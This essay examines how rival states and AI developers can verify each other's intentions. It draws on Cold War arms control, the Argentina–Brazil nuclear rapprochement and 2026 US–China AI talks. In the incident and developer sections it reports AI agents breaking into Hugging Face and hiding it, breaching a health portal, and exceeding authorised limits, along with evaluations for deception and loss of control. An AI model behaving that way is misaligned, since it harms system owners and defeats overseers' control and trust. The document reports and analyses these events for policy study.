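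Careful design can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time. American officials decided they could not accept their own proposal once they realised what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors narrower access. At one factory, inspectors used a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the risk acceptable.

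The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Governments also disagree about how much doubt to accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

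### How Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants

Argentina and Brazil have not fought each other since the 1820s, but in the 1970s each country's armed forces had plans for a war with the other. Both governments were also developing uranium enrichment outside any international safeguards. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, material for a bomb.

Argentina and Brazil's most bitter dispute was over the water of the Paraná River, where Brazil was building the Itaipu dam a few kilometres upstream from Argentina. The two governments tried and failed four times between 1967 and 1979 to draft an agreement on nuclear cooperation. They settled the dam dispute in 1979 and signed their first nuclear agreement in May 1980 (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015, *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*).

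In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant it had kept secret. The news surprised Brazil, which worked harder on its own enrichment programme. But Argentina's rulers had written privately to Brazil's president before going public, and according to Americas Quarterly (2015), Brazilian officials welcomed the gesture. When Brazil mastered enrichment in 1987, President José Sarney also sent an envoy with a letter to Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, before announcing it, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

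Alfonsín had already proposed mutual inspections in March 1985. Brazil declined, but agreed to a joint working group on nuclear policy. In July 1987 Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, and in April 1988 Sarney received him at Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó. That November, Sarney also visited an Argentine plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel.

The visits were persuasive because each government was showing its rival a sensitive site that no treaty required it to open. A government that planned to build a bomb there would probably have been more reluctant to let its rival in. A president on a tour could not, however, measure how far a plant had enriched its uranium.

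Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, writes that Argentina and Brazil built confidence through visits, trade and exchanges of technicians and students before they turned to formal inspection. The word "inspection" did not appear in any document they signed until 1989. He says they added inspections largely because other governments were still suspicious. In 1991 they signed a treaty that set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for nuclear material in both countries, and that December they also accepted international safeguards.

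Carasales was an Argentine ambassador, and this account flatters the diplomats. Pereira (2017) finds that a parallel Brazilian nuclear programme remained a source of mistrust after civilians took power, and that between 1988 and 1991 formal institutions ended the remaining mistrust. Reports in the mid-1980s also described shafts at Cachimbo, in Brazil, that looked suited to nuclear tests, and tours of enrichment plants could not have established what the shafts were for.

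Generals governed both countries when this cooperation began with the agreements of 1979 and 1980, but civilian rule helped it grow. Sarney took office in 1985 without having won a direct election, and he used his friendship with Alfonsín to strengthen his authority over the Brazilian army.

Carasales finds that Argentina's 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands drew attention away from its new relationship with Brazil. But defeat also brought down Argentina's military government, and Alfonsín, who won the election that followed, wanted closer ties with Brazil partly to restore his country's standing. Argentina and Brazil had reached their first nuclear agreement two years before the war, but nobody can tell how far they would have gone if the generals had stayed in power.

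The case was also easier than the one between Washington and Beijing. Mallea and colleagues conclude that there was no real security dilemma, because neither government seriously expected the other to have a bomb soon. Both also resented American limits on nuclear exports, which gave them a reason to work together. Much of the evidence comes from retired officials, who tended to remember the process as smoother than the documents show.

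### What a rival could check in AI

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any large training run (the computation that produces a model) before starting it. A joint body would compare records from data centres with lists of chips, and ask for access if they did not match. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but both would have to reveal much more than they would through an incident-reporting channel such as the one they announced in 2026.

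Some parts of AI development would be much easier to check than others.

| | What a rival could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Large buildings and their power supply | What the computers inside are doing |
| Chips | Declared stocks, compared with supply records | Chips that nobody has declared |
| Training runs | Usage logs from declared sites | A run split among several companies or countries |
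| Model behaviour | Results of tests on a model the developer provides | Harmful behaviour that the tests do not trigger |

Computing power is convenient to monitor because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but it is an imperfect measure of capability. A better algorithm could let a developer build a dangerous model while staying below the agreed limit. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers without a new training run by giving it more computing power when people use it.

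Model behaviour is the hardest to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with checking compliance with the 1987 missile treaty. Inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical, and experts on both sides could agree on what the reading meant. AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a model, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

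Even the records that are easy to collect could reveal too much. A list of chips and their connections would show China how quickly the United States could direct its computing power to a military project, and where the bottlenecks were. Usage records could show how often a company runs experiments. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that new technology can hinder arms control if it helps inspectors to spy as well as monitor. AI could worsen this problem, because a state could store a rival's records and analyse them later with better models.

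Daley fears a vicious circle. A state worried about spying releases less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying with their agreement. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first state more worried about spying.

One possible remedy is a chip that can prove how much computation it has done without revealing what it computed. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole inspection system could keep its secrets from a hostile government.

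Daley does not predict when the missing tools will be ready. The precedent he cites is discouraging, because an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for a ban on all nuclear tests. He wants AI companies, chip makers and government agencies to work in much shorter cycles and start before the two governments fix their negotiating positions. Declarations and logs could probably come fairly soon after an agreement, but a reliable test of what a model will do depends on scientific progress that nobody can schedule.

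### Keeping military computing separate

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about limits on superintelligence, though they agree that a treaty covering all AI would fail. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI. Governments could also keep the computers that run military AI away from the sites that train new models, so that inspectors could visit the training sites without seeing military work. Katzke and Futerman think this would take relatively little effort.

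Separation would protect some secrets, but not a company's training methods, which are valuable to a rival. A government might also train a forbidden model in its military data centres if inspectors could not enter them. The arrangement is safest if military sites are too small for a large training run and a rival can confirm this from outside, for instance from their power supply. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far fewer chips.

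They also argue that inspection does not have to be perfect, because both states greatly prefer shared restraint to a dangerous race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to its rival, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. This contradicts their text, so they probably swapped the two numbers. With that corrected, a state following Acemoglu and Wolitzky's rule needs only an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back in order to hold back itself.

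The figure is that low because Katzke and Futerman treat being exploited as hardly worse than racing, even though they also assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If a state that held back alone got −50 instead of 0, the required chance would rise to about 86 percent. Inspection would then have to be very good, though not perfect.

### Watching without permission

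If two states cannot agree on inspections, they can still spy on each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage relies on such spying, because a state has to know when its rival is making one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals could easily miss or misread the signs.

China might buy a large stock of chips for an ordinary cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. American spies might also miss a new method that mattered more than the chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. This shows that a government can misjudge a rival's progress, though it is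 weaker evidence that a rival could hide a huge project. Katzke and Futerman may be right that satellites would reveal such a project's buildings, even if nobody outside could tell how close the work inside was to success.

False alarms could be common even if a state's spies were good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Spies would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. By Bayes' rule, only 27 percent of alarms would point to a real bid. A cautious government would want to look more closely before attacking, but it might fear that it had no time if AI were improving very quickly.

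Inspections could help resolve such alarms, since an inspector could ask what the new chips were for. But a threat of sabotage would make rivals less willing to allow inspections, because a visit could also show a would-be saboteur which power line or cooling system to attack.

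## Near misses, shared dangers and the US–China talks of 2026

A crisis can change how two governments treat each other even if it ends without war. Each may learn that the other is less hostile than it had thought. Or each may learn that their rivalry could destroy them both, whatever the other wants, and still think as badly of the other as before.

The decision rule for racing or holding back uses p, the state's trust in its rival, and P, the payoff when both race. Learning that the rival is peaceful raises p, while learning that a race could end in disaster lowers P.

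A crisis can make a state more willing to cooperate even if it trusts its rival less. With the earlier invented payoffs, a state needs to be 75 percent sure of its rival to hold back, so it will race if it is only 70 percent sure. If a crisis lowers P from 1 to −1, the state needs to be only 50 percent sure, so it would hold back even if the rival's behaviour in the crisis had cut its confidence to 55 percent.

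### October 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis gave the United States new reasons to distrust the Soviet Union. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that Soviet nuclear missiles were in Cuba. Two days later, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told him at the White House that Soviet help to Cuba was purely defensive.

The crisis also showed Kennedy and Khrushchev how little they controlled, because several dangerous incidents happened that neither had ordered. On 27 October, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. American ships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain considered firing the torpedo and another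 officer talked him out of it, though historians disagree about the details.

Communication was slow as well. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later, to save time, Moscow announced by radio that Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles.

Kennedy and Khrushchev each learned something about the other's intentions, because each saw the other make concessions to avoid a war. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. But a hostile state may also want to avoid nuclear war, so these concessions were weak evidence of what either country would do when the danger was lower.

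### The steps of 1963

In his speech of 10 June 1963, Kennedy offered to pause atmospheric nuclear testing and appealed mainly to shared danger. He still called communism "profoundly repugnant", but argued that both sides had a deep interest in halting the arms race and that even the most hostile nations could be relied on to keep treaties that served their own interests.

Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for typed messages between Washington and Moscow, which opened at the end of August. President Johnson used it in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, he told Moscow that American planes were on their way to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an intervention in the war.

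A line like this is useful between states that distrust each other, since both lose if one misreads an accident. The test ban signed that August required a little more restraint, but it allowed underground tests, and both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

The missile build-up also continued after the Cuban missile crisis, which may even have encouraged it on the Soviet side. Soon afterwards, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union had backed down partly because it was weaker, and it spent the rest of the decade catching up. Leaders still feared both an accidental war and being the weaker side, and the two fears led to different policies.

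### Would seeing the danger change the AI race?

Katzke and Futerman argue that states with an accurate view of superintelligence would not want to race for it. The case for racing, as they describe it, assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue, without defending these assumptions, that anyone who accepts them should also accept that a race is extremely dangerous.

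The first danger is war, because a rival would have good reason to attack before a state's superintelligence project succeeded. The state could avoid this if its rival did not grasp what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no rival to race against. It could also hide the project, though its energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or the rival might not attack because it believed it could still win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

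The second is that the developers could lose control of the system, and a system able to overpower any army could also overpower its owner's army. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, since slow progress would let others catch up, and fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system.

The third danger is political. A company, agency or project leader that controlled such a system inside the winning state could use it against that state's own institutions. Katzke and Futerman are concerned about American democracy, but leaders in Beijing could fear something similar, since the Communist Party would not want a rival centre of power.

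In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing even if the other holds back (T > R). Katzke and Futerman argue that these dangers reverse the inequality and turn the game into a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. The peaceful states described earlier already had those preferences. Their argument goes further, implying that even a selfish state would behave like a peaceful one if it understood what a race could do to it.

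Suppose, with invented numbers, that shared restraint is worth 4 to each side. If nothing goes wrong, racing alone is worth 6, racing together is worth 1 and losing the race is worth −8. If either side races, there is a probability q of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with −20 instead. Racing alone is then worth 6 − 26q on average, which is less than 4 when q is above about 8 percent. A fairly small risk is therefore enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

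Recognising the danger is not enough to stop the race. With q at 10 percent, a state would still have to be 93 percent sure that its rival will hold back before holding back itself. With q at 30 percent, it would need to be only 52 percent sure. Across a wide range of beliefs, then, both governments would race even though they recognise the danger and would prefer restraint.

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows the same problem. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad for the United States as losing control. A government concerned with its own survival would then build it. If it thought the chance of China building it was only 5 percent, it would not.

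They suggest that it could help if one state bound itself to cooperate on the condition that the other does too. But much of the argument depends on governments judging the risk accurately. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, so a government that puts the risk at 2 percent has not obviously made a mistake. For that government, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma. It also doesn't help much if only one government sees the danger, because the other will race and the first will expect it to.

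It also matters whose AI a government fears. If officials believe that AI is dangerous whoever builds it, racing looks less attractive. If they mainly fear the rival's AI, falling behind looks worse, and they need more trust.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden.

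That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement reduced a danger to both countries and, as far as anyone knows, required neither to give anything up, since neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine. A predatory government would have been just as willing to agree, because it too would fear an automated nuclear war.

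Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that both governments afterwards confirmed they would start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would include a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This is a convenient subject for rivals because both governments can oppose criminals and terrorists without trusting each other.

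The first round took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), placed the round under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. That arrangement gives the AI talks a regular timetable and senior officials who already know each other. It could also allow the next tariff dispute to disrupt them, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that talks might go better if the two governments discussed chip exports separately.

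Trump then hosted Xi in Washington for three days. On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI.

Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to Washington through this dialogue. He also said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), but Washington has shown no interest in giving it that role.

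### A hotline for AI accidents

Bessent described the American aims at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said that each country should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", a phrase quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called on the two countries to cooperate and manage their differences carefully.

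EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Specialists interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, suggested several situations in which a government should use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

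Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, as in Chan's example, and Beijing at first thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that Beijing expects Washington to send a prompt warning after 80 percent of accidents and a false one after 20 percent of attacks. If a warning comes, Beijing's estimate that this was an accident rises to 80 percent. If none comes, it falls to 20 percent, so once the channel exists, Beijing has reason to treat silence as evidence of an attack.

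Washington might be silent because it doesn't know about an accident. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. If American companies told Washington about only half of their accidents, Washington could warn Beijing about only 40 percent of the total. If Beijing knew this, a warning would raise its estimate to 67 percent, and silence would lower it to 43 percent. Beijing would learn much less from the channel in either case.

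Triolo also thought the channel's survival in times of tension would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A useful report may have to explain how a system got past its safeguards, which a rival's hackers would want to know.

### The incidents of 2026

No AI incident in 2026 frightened governments as much as the Cuban missile crisis had. The best-known came in July, during a safety exercise, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and tried to conceal what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. These cases resemble the stray U-2 of 1962 in that nobody in authority had ordered the intrusions, but they did not bring two nuclear powers close to war.

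They also cannot explain why the talks began, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold them. Mythos, an Anthropic model, is more likely to have influenced that decision. Anthropic kept it from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. TAG24 says Mythos drew attention to the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and analysts said before the summit that both leaders worried about such attacks, autonomous weapons and new biological weapons. The July break-in may have helped shape the September agreement on an incident channel, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

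VOA linked these incidents to the channel. In the published accounts of his November speech, Bessent mentioned serious incidents but named none. He told CNBC on 20 November that any AI-based attack came from foreign models, which he called predominantly Chinese and "dangerous". This is wrong as a general claim, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models.

Bessent concluded that the best defence was for American developers to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman hope that recognising a danger would have nearly the opposite effect. A Chinese official could make Bessent's argument about American models, citing the summer's incidents. Both governments would then have learned that AI is dangerous and taken that as a reason to develop it faster.

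### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced that the two had agreed that military decisions should involve humans. He said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026).

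The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording could apply equally to weapons or chatbots. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the meeting.

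Even Bessent's version leaves its scope and verification unclear. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether human approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance.

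A person can also be involved without deciding much. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. The United States is under the same pressure. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

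If both governments mean it, the understanding still goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It might also give officials a basis for further agreements. But it is poor evidence of peaceful intent, because a government planning to attack its rival would also want to keep control of its own weapons.

The US and Chinese militaries have continued older kinds of crisis prevention. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) also reports that Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan on what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The plan's contents are not public.

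Both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Public reports do not yet show whether the round took place or what the two sides decided. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Talking while competing

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese orders were few because China was trying to build its own.

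The timing looks like a deliberate snub, though it may not have been one. The rules followed spying allegations involving Nvidia that had embarrassed the administration and exposed disagreements over chip policy. Beijing let the summit go ahead, which is modest evidence that it values the talks for their own sake.

The two countries were also accusing each other before the talks began. American developers have complained that Chinese companies practise distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and by May 2026 the White House was accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. China had blocked the American company Meta from buying a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents.

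Trump's statements are mixed. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted moderate rules for safety. Frudd (2026) also quotes him in *Bessent* as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". In Shenzhen that week he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements. He has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

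In Katzke and Futerman's terms, someone who believes that the winner takes everything and that the technology is almost completely good faces a prisoner's dilemma. The risk he sees may justify a hotline, but it is too small to make winning unattractive.

Beijing has not offered to slow down either. Guo said in May that the two countries should promote both the development and the governance of AI. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation. In his view, September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

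### Less hostile, or only more careful?

If Washington or Beijing had come to think better of the other's intentions, it should be more willing to take steps that a hostile rival could exploit, such as relaxing chip controls, letting the other side inspect data centres or accepting a limit on its own training runs. If it had only become more worried about accidents, it would choose steps that are safe whatever the rival wants, such as a hotline, a promise about human control or cooperation against criminals. Almost everything the two governments agreed in 2026 is of the second kind, and the November chip rules run counter to the first.

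This test could miss a real change of mind. Reagan's view of Moscow shifted before American policy did, which historians know because they can read the documents. Officials in Washington or Beijing may likewise have privately become more trusting while companies, legislators or scandals kept policy from changing.

The leaders' public warmth is weak evidence of either country's intentions. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "As long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Such gestures require almost no sacrifice. Trump's remark also ties the good relationship to himself and Xi, and Trump must leave office in January 2029, so it gives Beijing no reason to trust the next president.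 Xi's account of the meeting included a warning over Taiwan, where the two countries' suspicions of each other have little to do with AI.

Opinion polls suggest that Americans' view of China has softened slightly, but the change started too early for the talks to have caused it. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who called China an enemy fell from 42 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. The question was about China in general, and people who no longer call China an enemy may still not want to share control of AI with it.

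Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic aim for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Even a conversation that limited could matter, because neither government can expect restraint from a rival that doesn't see the danger. But it could also go badly if each side spends it blaming the other's models.

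The two governments may next take up a harder subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Gilad Abiri proposes that they discuss this in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article published on 24 November. Bessent had already said he wanted to compare testing methods. A government could not promise much about pre-release requirements unless it knew what its own companies do before a release and could persuade or force them to do what it promised.

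## How AI developers read each other, and how states read developers

Companies decide most of what happens to an AI model before its release, and they reveal more to their rivals than governments do. Developers publish reports on their models' risks and sell the models to the public, so competitors can test them from the day of release. Staff also change employers, and researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic.

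Companies also answer to investors and courts that a government can ignore. A developer that needs billions from investors can't easily promise never to sell a better product than its main competitor. But a court can make a company keep its promises, which no court can do to the United States or China. A developer might therefore hold back alongside a rival it distrusts if the law would punish that rival for racing. This works best within one country, because American law binds both OpenAI and Anthropic but has little power over how DeepSeek trains its models in China.

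Testing a finished model tells a competitor much more about its abilities than about how carefully the developer built it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### The quarrel over *Decoding Intentions*

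*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of costly signals to AI companies. It sorts AI measures by Quek's four kinds of cost. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands, while test facilities are a sunk cost. Tracking how data centres use their chips is an installment cost. Research on making models easier to interpret is a reducible cost, because it may pay for itself later.

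The report also compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and published a detailed account of the risks of its newer model, GPT-4, the following March. CSET saw that account as a signal of concern for safety, but thought the rush that ChatGPT had started overshadowed it. Anthropic held back its model, Claude, until another company had released something similar. CSET treated the lost revenue as an installment cost, and the delay as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

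Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was a fairly good signal of restraint, since a company determined to win would have been very reluctant to give up being first. But nobody outside Anthropic could tell how good Claude was in 2022, or whether the company was ready to serve millions of users. The delay also did not commit Anthropic to holding back later models.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the report came out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that it criticised OpenAI and praised a competitor while American regulators were investigating the company. Toner, who had written about signals as a researcher, defended the report as academic work, but Altman took it as a signal from one of his own directors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within a week, and Toner left the board. The report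 was one of several grievances, so it can't explain the dismissal by itself.

Few people in this field are complete outsiders. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that CSET received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. A suspicious rival could cite this funding as a reason to call CSET's comparison biased, though it doesn't show that it was.

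### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened one of its best-known promises, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. The new version made the pledge conditional, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A peaceful state reasons the same way when it expects its rival to exploit its restraint.

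The new policy was public, but competitors could interpret it in two ways. Anthropic may have been honest about what it would have done anyway, or it may have shown that a public promise binds a company only until keeping it becomes expensive. Dropping the pledge seems to have done Anthropic little harm, since investors bought its shares in huge quantities nine months later.

In April Anthropic again withheld a model from the public, this time Mythos. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic still published a 244-page report on the model and gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Other developers were doing something similar, and that month TIME ran an article headed *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026).

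*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company could fake a sign of good intent, and how the sign's meaning might change once companies have a reason to abuse it. Anthropic could not easily have faked Mythos's abilities, because its partners were using the model. But calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is. If customers and investors reward companies for saying this, less careful companies will say it too.

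OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn are harder to judge. In August it said it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it announced a broader pause. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The pauses delayed OpenAI in a fast-moving contest, and shelving the release presumably lost it some sales. However, a company that cared only about profit might also withhold a product that could damage its customers' systems. Competitors could see that the model had not appeared, but they had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what was happening inside its data centres.

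Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training that summer. It had found security breaches by its own models, which gave it a separate reason to stop, so the suspension was not necessarily a reply to OpenAI.

Employees of AI companies can also send signals, as they did with the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They cannot order a pause, but those who publicly call for one may be risking their jobs or the value of their company shares, so their appeal is harder to dismiss as publicity than the same words from a chief executive.

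### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, Apollo Research welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings.

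Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started to receive employee-like access. The team has six people, with company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results.

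OpenAI took about nine weeks to name its first assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

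The clearest contrast is between METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe the OpenAI arrangement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
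| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block a report but can ask to remove narrow categories, such as customer data | Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it prints |
| Gaps in a report | METR can say what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees | Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions |

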